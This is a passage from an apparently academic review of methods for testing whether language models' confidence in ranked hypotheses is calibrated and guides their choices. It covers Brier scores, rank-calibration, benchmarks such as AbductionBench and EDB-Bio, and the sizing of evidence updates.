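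Training a model to reason can also change its style without a matching change in its confidence. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence estimated from hidden states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The trained model wrote more expressions of hesitation and self-correction, and its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Yona and colleagues similarly warn that a model may learn to hedge whenever a prompt mentions something rare, without drawing on its internal state. On average, MetaFaith's prompts barely changed the faithfulness of reasoning models.

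### A circular yardstick

In both MetaFaith and the study of hedges, "intrinsic confidence" is the consistency of sampled answers. Keeling and Street doubt that this consistency reveals a credence, so using it to judge a model's words partly assumes what they dispute. Suppose a model has a credence of 60% in the pupil, but its training has taught it to name the pupil every time, so its consistency is 1. Its faithfulness will be 0.6 if it reports its credence accurately, with a decisiveness of 0.6, but 1 if it misreports its credence by claiming to be certain.

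The choice of confidence estimate can also bias the result. Liu and colleagues tried other estimates in preliminary experiments but left them out of the main ones because they agreed poorly with the decisiveness of the model's wording. Choosing an estimate for its agreement with the model's wording tends to make the model look more faithful. For reasoning models, however, sampling gave the lowest faithfulness of the three estimates.

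Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal independent of the estimator. That is possible, but the estimators could also be measuring different things. For example, a model might be confident about the wording of its next step but uncertain whether that step leads to the right painter.

Yona and colleagues avoid much of the circularity by treating "I am confident" as only a prediction that the model would repeat its answer. Anyone can check that prediction by sampling more answers, but the statement is then no longer evidence of whether the model believes the answer.

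### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character, without writing out the answer or any reasoning first. They also trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6%.

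Additional training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35%. The researchers inferred that each model had some access to its own tendencies that another model trained on its behaviour lacked.

The most relevant result for rankings concerns how well a model predicts the whole distribution of its own answers. If a model asked to name an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a" and a 30% chance that it is "e". After training, Llama's predictions on a similar task differed from its actual frequencies by an average of 8.7 points, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama. Llama's predictions were also calibrated for its second and third most likely answers, although the training had included only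 the most likely one.

In another test, Binder and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training that changed its behaviour but included no questions about its own answers. When GPT-4o then predicted its own behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

These results suggest that a report can depend on a model's own state as well as on general knowledge about models. But the models' ability to predict their own behavior was limited. Before the special training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not predict features of long outputs such as stories. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change an answer when challenged (74.5% against 76.5%). The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

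Predicting an answer is also different from judging whether it is true. As described earlier, Ashuach and colleagues found that models have at most a small advantage in judging their own correctness. Both findings can hold, because a model might predict better than anyone else that it will name the pupil in 55% of its answers, yet have no advantage in judging who painted the portrait.

### What agreement between methods would show

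If the stated numbers, sampled answers, token probabilities and recommended tests all rank the pupil first, Rembrandt second and the copyist third, the order is unlikely to be a quirk of one method, and the museum can use it to predict what the model will do. But the methods are not independent. As Keeling and Street point out, the prompt and temperature determine the token probabilities, which determine the samples and the stated numbers. If a model favoured Rembrandt only because the name is common in its training data, this preference could appear in every measurement.

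Intervening on the model's internal signals would give stronger evidence. If weakening one signal lowered the model's stated confidence in the pupil, reduced the share of samples naming the pupil and changed the test the model recommended, a common state would probably be responsible for all three changes. The model's confidence could still be badly calibrated. For example, all the methods could give the pupil a probability of 80% in a type of attribution where pupils are responsible only half the time.

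Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was often not the one it rated highest, which could mean the model had no single ranking or that one of the methods measured the ranking badly. Differences in the numbers matter less if the order stays the same. If the order changes with every method, "the model's ranking" has no clear meaning until someone specifies a method.

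### Whether the argument needs literal credences

The argument for testing a system's own ranking mostly doesn't depend on whether models literally have credences. A calibration test works for any forecaster. The claim that a system acts on its own ranking requires an ordering stable enough to guide what the system asserts and investigates. A behaviourist would count a sufficiently consistent pattern of choices as a credence. A mentalist would want evidence of an internal state that causes the choices, but could still accept that the pattern needs testing.

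A model can lie about its credence in a hypothesis only if it has one. If it has none, its statement of 70% can still be a bad prediction of what it will say or do next, which users often need to know.

But an ordering is not enough for calibration, which needs numbers. These can come from the model's statements, its samples or its choices at different odds, and a good result for one source doesn't show that the others are calibrated. An evaluator who has tested only samples should claim calibration only for the model's sample shares, not for the model as a whole. If the museum plans to let the model order laboratory tests, it should first check the numbers that predict which tests the model orders.

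## Testing a set of ranked hypotheses against the truth

A garage asks a model why a car won't start. The model assigns a probability of 50% to a flat battery, 30% to a faulty starter motor and 10% to a failed fuel pump, which leaves 10% for all other causes. The mechanic fits a new starter motor and the car starts. A test that scores only the first choice would mark this answer wrong, just as it would an answer that never mentioned the starter motor.

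The summed Brier score uses all four numbers, including the remainder:

(0.5 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.76.

The score would have been 0.36 if the battery had been flat, and 1.16 if the cause had been the fuel pump or something unlisted. If the confidences are calibrated, the score averages 0.64 over many cars.

### First choice, listed hypotheses and whole set

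Suppose the model gives these four numbers for 100 cars. (In practice the numbers vary, so the evaluator sorts them into bins.) To check the first choice, the evaluator compares 50% with the share of cars that had a flat battery. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls agreement between these two figures top-class calibration. To check every listed hypothesis, the evaluator also compares 30% with the share of faulty starter motors and 10% with the share of failed pumps. To check the set as a whole, the evaluator compares the list's total, 90%, with the share of cars whose cause was on the list.

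The table shows four invented models that give the same confidences but have different results. The errors are gaps between confidence and frequency.

| Model | Battery | Starter | Pump | Unlisted | First-choice error | Average error, listed hypotheses | Set error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Omits causes | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
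| Misorders the runners-up | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Has the wrong favourite | 30 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.72 |

Testing only the first choice would pass the model that omits causes and the model that misorders its runners-up, while testing only the set would pass the model with the wrong first choice. The Brier score is worse than 0.64 for all three miscalibrated models, but it is the same for each, so it doesn't show which fault a model has.

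Pooling hypotheses by confidence can also hide errors. Suppose a model gives 30% confidence to some first-choice hypotheses, of which 50% are correct, and to an equal number of second-choice hypotheses, of which 10% are correct. Overall, 30% are correct, so the model appears calibrated even though its confidence is too low for the first choices and too high for the second. The evaluator should therefore check calibration separately at each rank.

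With 100 cars, an observed frequency of 30% has a 95% interval from about 22% to 40%. That is narrow enough to detect the 20-point errors in the table but not an error of five points. The hypotheses for one car are also not independent, since if one is true the others are false, so the evaluator should resample whole cars rather than single hypotheses to calculate an interval for the pooled error.

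### When several hypotheses can be true

Adding the confidences is correct only if the hypotheses exclude each other. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, use two formulas for the probability that a list of *K* answers contains at least one correct answer. If only one answer can be correct, the set confidence is

*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*_K.

If several can be correct, it is one minus the product of the misses:

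1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*_K).

Suppose the garage asks which parts are faulty instead of which one stopped the car. The battery and the starter motor can both be faulty, so the same confidences give a set confidence of 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 68.5%, rather than 90%.

The product formula assumes that the faults are independent, given what the model knows about the car. But a worn starter motor can drain a battery, so the two faults may tend to occur together. The probability of at least one fault would be only 50% if every car with a bad starter motor or pump also had a bad battery, and 90% if no car had two of the faults. Perfectly calibrated confidences in the individual parts are compatible with any value in this range. A set error may therefore come from the formula rather than the model. The evaluator can avoid this by asking the model directly how likely it is that at least one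 listed part is faulty.

Puri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to list three answers with a confidence in each. On DDXPlus, a medical dataset that accepts several diagnoses per patient, the calibration error was 0.01 for the first answer, 0.04 for all listed answers and 0.02 for the set. The errors were much higher, at 0.31, 0.21 and 0.44, on general-knowledge questions from which the researchers had removed some necessary information. The model tended to make its three confidences sum to 1, although the list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time.

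Set errors can be compared only between lists made in the same way. Three separate samples may all name the battery, but a model that must list three different causes will cover more possibilities. Puri and colleagues therefore compare only the first answer when one model produces a list and another is sampled repeatedly.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument questions the inference that the best explanation on a list is true. Suppose a mechanic finds that a flat battery explains the facts better than a bad starter motor or a failed pump. To conclude that the battery is flat, the mechanic must also assume that the best of all possible explanations is usually on the list. That would require a special talent for thinking of the best explanation, which van Fraassen finds it implausible that people have.

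One of several replies discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, along lines that Peter Lipton proposed, is to add the hypothesis that none of the others is true. The list then covers every possibility, but "something else is wrong with the car" makes no clear predictions, so it would rank low as an explanation even when the unlisted cause would have ranked first if someone had thought of it.

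Another reply is to accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, or "satisfactory" in Alan Musgrave's version. This would stop the mechanic from accepting a poor explanation because the others are worse, but nobody has yet supplied a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers instead weakens the conclusion. If the battery hypothesis explains the facts better than its rivals, the mechanic may infer that it is closer to the truth than they are, but not that it is true. This avoids the objection, but the mechanic still doesn't know whether to buy a battery.

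A calibration test gives a different, partial answer to van Fraassen's objection. If the model's list included the true cause for 90 of 100 similar cars, the garage has evidence that the next list probably will too, without assuming that the model has a special talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. The garage can also assign a probability to the cause being unlisted, even though "something else" is a poor explanation. Calculating that probability with Bayes' theorem would require knowing how likely the symptoms are if the cause is unlisted, but the garage can estimate it from how often past lists omitted the true cause. Van Fraassen's objection still largely holds for a new scientific question with no comparable resolved cases.

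### Eliciting and scoring the remainder

The simplest way to elicit a remainder is to include "None of the above" in the distribution the model states, as Wang and colleagues did for open questions. Removing the option raised GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.100 to 0.126, a much smaller increase than for the small Qwen model described earlier. On HotpotQA, both models generally listed more alternatives and gave "None of the above" a higher probability when they were less confident in their first choice. However, the probability of "None of the above" dropped sharply when confidence in the first choice was between 30% and 40%.

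As described earlier, leftover token probabilities don't measure the remainder. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls probability outside the declared answers "unexpressed mass" and attributes it to meanings or wordings those answers don't cover.

The Brier score can include "none of these" as one more hypothesis, which gets the remaining probability and is true when every listed cause is false. This works well if everyone assigns probabilities to the same list. If the model writes its own list, it can include only a very unlikely cause, such as a meteorite strike, and give 100% to "none of these", which would earn a perfect score of 0 on almost every car. The evaluator therefore also has to report how often the list contains the true cause.

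The evaluator can also delete the true cause from some lists, say those for 20 of 100 cars chosen at random. A model that always gives "none of these" 20% will be perfectly calibrated about the remainder, even though its answers don't distinguish lists that are missing the cause from lists that include it. The evaluator can use AUROC to measure how well the remainders separate the 20 altered lists from the other 80. Nothing in the model's input indicates that a fifth of the answers were deleted, so a calibration error on these lists is weak evidence about its remainders in ordinary use.

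### Rankings without probabilities

Some methods only rank hypotheses, or give them scores with no fixed scale. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed rank-calibration for these cases, which requires that answers with higher confidence be right more often on average, whatever the scores are. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2, are obsolete, but the definition is still useful.

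To measure rank-calibration error, the evaluator sorts answers by confidence into groups of equal size. For each group, the evaluator finds the share of other groups with at least as much confidence and the share with at least as much accuracy, then takes the absolute difference. Suppose four groups, from most to least confident, are right 80%, 40%, 60% and 20% of the time. For the second group, one of the other three has higher confidence but two have higher accuracy, so the difference is 1/3. The third group also has a difference of 1/3, and the others have none. The error is the average of the four differences, 1/6.

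If the rank-calibration error is zero and every answer is either right or wrong, there is exactly one order-preserving way to convert the scores into calibrated probabilities. Finding it requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. Huang and colleagues also proved that rank-calibration error and ordinary calibration error can take any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5, so neither measure can replace the other.

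Their method compares answers to different questions. An evaluator can test the order within a hypothesis set by calculating accuracy at each rank. The first choice should be true more often than the second, and the second more often than the third. For the calibrated model in the table, the accuracies are 50%, 30% and 10%.

Pairwise accuracy compares the true hypothesis with each false one on the list and measures how often the true one ranks higher. A list of three causes that includes the true one gives two such pairs. The true cause wins both if it ranks first, one if second and neither if third. The calibrated model therefore gets 50 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 130 of 180 pairs right, or 72%, while guessing would get half right. The model that omits causes gets 110 of 140 pairs right, or 79%. It scores higher despite having the worse lists, because the 30 cars whose cause it never listed contribute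 no pairs. Reports of pairwise accuracy therefore need to include the share of lists that contain the truth.

A ranking alone doesn't show how probable any hypothesis is. The order battery, starter motor, pump is the same whether the confidences are 50%, 30% and 10% or 98%, 1% and 0.5%. It also doesn't show how much probability is left for causes not on the list, or whether the model is surer about this car than about the next one. An evaluator could give the three ranks probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, based on how often each rank was correct in the past, but every car would then get the same probabilities, however clear its symptoms.

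### Where the truth comes from

Each source of truth has its own weakness.

| Source | What settles the question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later experiments | The result of a test run after the model answers | Slow, and one result may fit several hypotheses |
| Puzzles with a computable posterior | An exact probability, calculated from a stated prior and likelihoods | Success may not carry over to problems with unknown likelihoods |
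| Diagnostic datasets | The diagnosis recorded with each case | The record may be wrong, incomplete or already familiar to the model |
| Resolved forecasts | Whether the event happened | Usually about events rather than their causes |

Puzzles need far fewer cases than the other sources. If the exact probability of a faulty starter motor is 45% and a model assigns it 30%, a single puzzle is enough to show that the model is 15 points too low. But the 45% is correct only under the puzzle's assumptions. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* therefore describes its "reference posterior" as depending on the chosen evidence model, prior and likelihood.

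Hypotheses can be checked against published experiments without a long wait. In *MolQuest*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models identify 530 molecules from real laboratory data in the chemical literature. The models chose which measurements to request, then gave one structure and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 51.5%, with a calibration error of 23.9%. (This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so it isn't directly comparable with the expected calibration errors above.) DeepSeek V3.1 was right 7.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 52.0%. Eight of the 12 models had a higher calibration error when they chose the measurements themselves than when they received all the data at once. The models gave a confidence only for their final structure, so the results don't show whether they had a well-calibrated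 ranking of the alternatives.

Calibration results on a diagnostic dataset can't be interpreted without knowing what the dataset counts as correct. In DDXPlus, the reference answer is a list of conditions that are plausible given the patient's symptoms, not the one disease the patient has. Puri and colleagues show an output that gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. These confidences are reasonable if the patient has exactly one of the three, but if all three are on the reference list, the dataset counts each as true and the confidences look far too low. A model that scores well on this dataset has learned how often a diagnosis appears on such lists, so a doctor shouldn't read its confidence as the probability that the patient has the disease.

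### Acceptable answers, familiar cases and automatic graders

Several answers may be acceptable, either because the evidence can't distinguish between them or because more than one is true. GEAR bases its argument against single reference answers on the first reason. If the evidence can't distinguish between the answers, the evaluator can wait for more evidence or score the model against a computed posterior. If more than one is true, the evaluator treats each hypothesis as a separate yes-or-no question. In both cases, the evaluator should first merge duplicates such as "flat battery" and "discharged battery", which would otherwise count as two hypotheses.

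Partly correct answers cause a related problem. Many evaluators score an answer's similarity to a reference text and count the answer as correct if the score exceeds a threshold, but the choice of threshold can change which confidence measure looks best. On trivia questions answered by GPT-3.5-turbo, Huang and colleagues found that confidence from token probabilities was the worst measure at separating correct from incorrect answers when the threshold was below 0.2 and the best when it was above 0.8. Their rank-calibration error avoids the threshold by using the similarity scores directly.

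If a model has seen a case and its solution in training, it can be certain and correct without weighing any hypotheses. Its good calibration may then disappear on new cases. Han and colleagues reduced this risk by taking more than half of their molecules from recent publications. Excluding difficult cases can also distort measured calibration. Wang and colleagues kept only the 644 clinical cases in one dataset that GPT-5 could solve, because many others were too hard for most models. Models could be much more overconfident on the excluded cases.

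Grading by another model can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of true hypotheses and accepts 10% of false ones. When a calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to each of many hypotheses, about 90% of them are true, but the grader will accept only about 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. Of the hypotheses assigned 10% confidence, the grader will accept about 17%. The model will therefore seem overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. Experts can estimate both of the grader's error rates by grading a sample of the hypotheses, which should include low-ranked ones as well as first choices.

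### What AbductionBench records

Most current tests of explanatory reasoning don't collect the numbers that these checks require. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) combines 27 datasets from ten fields, including medical diagnosis, detective stories and computer failures, and tests eight language models and Jev, the system mentioned earlier that returns probabilities without writing text. The benchmark records whether answers are correct, using exact checks where possible and a grading model for most free-text explanations. It doesn't collect confidences from the language models, and its measure of "uncertainty" counts hedges and expressions of doubt in their written reasoning. Jev returns a probability for each option, but the researchers recorded only its choice.

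For most tasks, the researchers sampled three answers to each question. Counting how often each explanation appeared would give a crude implicit ranking, with shares limited to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but the published results include only average scores and their variation. The grading instructions also mark an explanation as incorrect if it hedges without committing. A model that wrote "probably the battery, possibly the starter motor" could therefore score zero whichever part was faulty.

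In one murder mystery, GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning described the real culprit, Justin Tanner, as a likely suspect, but its final answer was another man, Ed Puckett. Unlike a single answer, a ranked list with probabilities would show whether Tanner was a close second or a distant one. Such lists would also help explain why, on a dataset of everyday stories, models averaged 84.5% accuracy when choosing between explanations but 38.2% when writing their own. The models may not have generated the reference explanation, or they may have considered it and chosen another, possibly one just as plausible.

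The benchmark serves its purpose of comparing accuracy across many kinds of task, but the researchers don't present it as a test of calibration. Of the 25 published ways of testing explanatory reasoning they compared, only MolQuest tested whether confidence was calibrated. MolQuest isn't among the benchmark's 27 datasets, and models taking it report confidence in just one hypothesis. The researchers also didn't systematically measure the grading model's reliability, though they reviewed random samples of its verdicts.

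### Scoring the model's ranking and a rubric on the same cases

A garage could compare a model's own ranking with an external rubric on 600 cars repaired after the model's training cutoff. Mechanics would confirm the cause of each fault by checking that the repair worked and testing the old part. The evaluator would use 200 cars for fitting and 400 for the test, and would collect the data in five steps.

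1. The model lists three possible causes for each car. The evaluator replaces any duplicates and then fixes the list.
2. In a new conversation, the model gives a probability to each cause and to "none of these", with a total of 100%.
3. In another conversation, the model chooses which cause to check first, with all checks taking equal time and money. This shows whether it acts on the ranking it states.
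4. Raters who can't see the model's probabilities or choice give each cause 0 to 10 points for simplicity and for the symptoms it explains. The average is the rubric score.
5. Two mechanics who can't see any of these numbers decide which listed cause, if any, matches the confirmed one.

The rubric scores must become probabilities before the evaluator can compare them with the model's. If *r* is the share of the 200 fitting lists that omitted the true cause, and *s*ᵢ is the rubric score for cause *i*, one simple conversion is

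*p*ᵢ = (1 − *r*) × exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*),

with *T* chosen to minimise the Brier score on the fitting cars. Suppose *r* is 10%, *T* is 4, and the rubric gives 6 points to the battery, 9 to the starter motor and 3 to the pump. The converted probabilities are 25%, 53% and 12%, with a remainder of 10%. If the starter motor is at fault, the rubric's Brier score is 0.31 and the model's is 0.76. If the battery is flat, the rubric scores 0.87 and the model 0.36.

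The evaluator would average the difference between the two Brier scores over the 400 test cars. If the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.5, their average would have a standard error of about 0.025, so the test could detect an advantage of about 0.05. The calibration errors for the first choice, the listed causes and the whole set would then show where the advantage came from. Both sides use the same lists, so neither can gain by thinking of better causes.

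The conversion uses 200 known outcomes, which gives the rubric an advantage. The evaluator should therefore score the model's confidences as stated, to measure the model's own calibration, and again after recalibrating them on the same 200 cars, to compare the model fairly with the rubric.

Cars on which the two rankings disagree are the most useful for judging which order is better. Suppose the model and the rubric put different causes first for 120 cars, and the model is right about 60 of them, the rubric about 40 and neither about 20. The model's first choice was right for 60% of the 100 cars on which either was right, with a 95% interval from 50% to 69%. This is only weak evidence that the model's first choices are better.

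The evaluator can also use the fitting cars to combine the model's confidence and the rubric score in one formula. If this formula predicts the causes of the test cars better than the model's recalibrated confidence alone, the rubric score adds information. If it doesn't, the garage has no reason to give a cause a higher probability for scoring well on the rubric.

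## Testing how confidence changes with evidence

A baker tells a model that their bread did not rise and that the yeast did not foam in warm sugar water, which is good evidence that the yeast is dead. The model gives that explanation a probability of 80%. The 80% doesn't show whether the model used the evidence about foaming. The model may have moved up from 50% because of it, or it may say 80% whenever bread fails to rise. A calibration test might not distinguish these cases, because always answering 80% is calibrated if dead yeast causes 80% of such failures.

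An evaluator can distinguish these cases by asking for the probability in two separate conversations, one with the foam test and one without it. The difference between the two answers measures the model's response to the evidence.

### Weight of evidence

Percentage points are a poor measure of this response, because a model that starts at 95% has almost no room to rise. Odds avoid the problem. By Bayes' theorem, evidence *E* changes the odds of a hypothesis *H* as follows:

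odds after = odds before × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false).

The weight of evidence is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Its usual unit, the deciban, comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

weight = 10 log₁₀(odds after / odds before).

A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 80% to odds of 4, so the move from 50% to 80% is 10 log₁₀ 4, or about 6 decibans. A flat result in the foam test has this weight if dead yeast is four times as likely as live yeast to stay flat. Evidence of the same weight would raise a model's confidence from 5% to 17%, or from 80% to 94%. The weights of separate pieces of evidence add up if the pieces are independent given whether the hypothesis is true.

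When there are several hypotheses, evidence has a separate weight for each pair. Suppose the model gives dead yeast 60%, a cold kitchen 30% and old flour 10%. It then learns a fact that has a 20% probability if the yeast is dead, 80% if the kitchen is cold and 40% if the flour is old. Multiplying each starting confidence by the matching probability and rescaling the results to total 100% gives 30%, 60% and 10%. The cold kitchen started 3 decibans behind dead yeast and gained 6, so it now leads by 3.

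### EDB-Bio

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark for measuring such changes on real scientific data. It has 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and 6,000 for its main test, divided equally among three domains. A published experiment has directly tested each hypothesis, and the researchers withhold its result and use it as the correct answer.

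| Domain | Example hypothesis | Withheld result |
|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on cancer cells | The drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in the cell line SNU-1 | Supported |
| Gene knockouts in cancer cells | The cell line MERO25 needs the gene DIS3L to grow | Not supported |
| Genetic associations in people | The T version of the variant rs2238689 lowers a measure of fats in the blood | Supported |

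The model sees up to 16 related or irrelevant results and must then state the probability that the withheld result supports the hypothesis. In the encorafenib example, the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cell line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin cell line. A different drug had no clear effect in SNU-1, and three other results involved unrelated drugs and cells.

For 768 of the test hypotheses, the researchers asked for a probability before giving any evidence and again after each item of evidence. The resulting 17 probabilities per hypothesis show how much each item changed the model's confidence. EDB-Bio compares a hypothesis only with its own negation, so it does not test whether models reorder several rival explanations correctly.

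Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also used proper scoring rules to train three versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0. The first states a probability immediately, the second reasons before stating one, and the third is a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text. The table gives averages over the three domains. Calibration error here is similar to ECE but uses a smooth curve instead of bins.

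| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 | – |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3, immediate | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 | 0.215 |
| Ibis0, immediate | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
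| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones much more often than chance. But their Brier scores were worse than they would have been if the models had always answered 50%, the share of hypotheses in the test that were true. The researchers call the models underconfident because hypotheses were true more often than the models predicted. Many of the predicted probabilities were below 50%, so one could equally say the models were too sure the hypotheses were false.

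Part of the explanation may be that the researchers selected hypotheses so that half would be true, a much higher share than in the original data. Only about 9% of the original drug measurements show a significant effect, and a gene is essential to a cell line in about 10% of the knockout data. If a model started from these natural frequencies, its confidence would be about 10 decibans too low even if it weighed the evidence perfectly. Claude Opus 5 had a calibration error of only 0.079 on the catalogue of genetic associations, which consists mostly of confirmed findings, compared with more than 0.3 in each of the other domains. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

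### What recalibration and training added

Igoe and colleagues also recalibrated the models' probabilities separately for each domain by multiplying the log-odds by one number and adding another. They fitted these two numbers on half the hypotheses and applied them to the other half. GPT-5.6-Sol's calibration error fell from 0.260 to 0.024, and its Brier score matched that of the Ibis0 version that reasons. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from the scale of its probabilities.

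Recalibration barely changed any model's AUROC, so the classifier's better ranking still gave it the best Brier score.

Training improved both the ranking and the scale, but when the researchers trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third, only the improvement in scale transferred.

| Domain left out of training | Brier score when left out | Brier score when included |
|---|---|---|
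| Drug effects | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Gene knockouts | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic associations | 0.299 | 0.154 |

The classifier beat a constant answer of 50% without training in the domain only on gene knockouts. In each domain left out of training, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in the calibration part of the Brier score, but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. The calibration result may be too favourable, because half the hypotheses are true in every domain. A classifier that had learned only to centre its answers on 50% would keep its calibration improvement in a new domain with the same balance, but might lose it where true hypotheses are rare.

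The step-by-step probabilities also show how much of the classifier's accuracy came from the evidence. On genetic associations, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before seeing any evidence, and 16 items added only 5 percentage points. The genetic results are therefore a poor test of how well it weighs evidence. On gene knockouts, it started near 50% and gained 18 points. For 53% of the genetic test hypotheses, the withheld result had appeared as evidence somewhere in the training data. Removing all such hypotheses changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so this overlap doesn't explain most of their advantage.

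### Are the updates the right size?

A model can change its confidence in the right direction but by too much. To test for this, Igoe and colleagues group a model's updates by the confidence it had before each one. Within each group, they compare how often hypotheses were true after updates of different sizes.

Suppose a model starts at 50% on many hypotheses. When the next piece of evidence barely changes its confidence, half of the hypotheses are true, which is odds of 1. When the evidence raises its confidence by 6 decibans, 80% should be true. If only 67% are true, the odds are 2, so the evidence justified a rise of 3 decibans instead of 6. The slope is the justified change divided by the actual change, which is 0.5 here. A slope below 1 means the model over-reacts to evidence, and a slope above 1 means it under-reacts.

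Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered immediately. When its confidence rose from 50% to 80%, the evidence on average justified a rise to only about 54%. Training raised this slope from 0.13 to 0.89, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. The classifier had the best Brier score and AUROC, but its slope was 0.41. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89.

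Random variation makes the models that write out a probability seem to over-react more than they do. If a model gives 50% and then 60% only because its replies vary, the test counts this as an update that no evidence justified. The classifier always gives the same number for the same input, so random variation doesn't affect its slope. The 0.89 is limited in a different way, because the test leaves out cases where a model repeats its previous probability, and the immediate version of Ibis0 did this after 68% of the new items.

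The total change in a model's confidence over 16 items doesn't show whether it weighs evidence well. Qwen3, when answering immediately, moved furthest towards the truth, by an average of 4.4 decibans, but had the worst Brier score. Claude Opus 5 moved least, by 1.4 decibans, which would raise confidence in the true hypothesis from 50% to 58%.

The researchers also tested whether models changed their confidence more when the evidence was more relevant, using biologists' ranking of evidence types. For the immediate version of Ibis0, the rank correlation between relevance and update size was 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the domain. This was the closest match of any model, but still weak. On genetic associations, every model gave more weight to results about the same variant than the biologists' ranking implied. The researchers note that either the models or the ranking could be wrong.

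### Choosing the next experiment

A model's choice of experiment shows whether its confidence guides what it does. A good choice has a high expected information gain, the amount by which its result should reduce uncertainty on average. For a hypothesis with probability *p*, uncertainty in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.72 bits at 80% or 20%. If *q* is the probability of a supporting result, the expected gain is

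H(now) − [*q* × H(after a supporting result) + (1 − *q*) × H(after an opposing result)].

Suppose the baker's model assigns a 50% probability to dead yeast before the foam test. It predicts that the test is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits. If checking the date on the flour would move the probability only to 55% or 45%, the expected gain is 0.007 bits, so the model should choose the foam test.

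Igoe and colleagues gave models a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments with hidden results. In some runs, a model directly chose the experiment that would change its belief most. In others, a program used the Ibis0 classifier's probabilities, and possible results simulated by another trained model, to calculate the expected gain of every experiment. The program's first choice reduced uncertainty by an average of 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for models that chose directly and 0.023 for random choice.

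This comparison favours the program, because the researchers measured every reduction in uncertainty with the same classifier the program used to choose experiments. A model that correctly picked the experiment most informative for itself could still score badly. The program had a slight advantage over Claude Opus 5 in the probability assigned to the correct answer, though the program needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given probability.

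The immediate version of Ibis0 had the lowest calibration error of any model, but when asked to choose an experiment, it did no better than the others. Its training rewarded stated probabilities and gave it no practice in choosing. Calibrated confidence helped only when a program used it to make the choice.

An evaluator could test whether any model's stated confidence predicts which experiments it chooses by asking for its current confidence in each hypothesis, the probability of each possible result, and the confidence it would have after each result. The evaluator could then use these answers to calculate the expected gain from each experiment. If the model repeatedly chose experiments with a low expected gain when all the options cost the same, its stated confidence would be a poor guide to what it will investigate.

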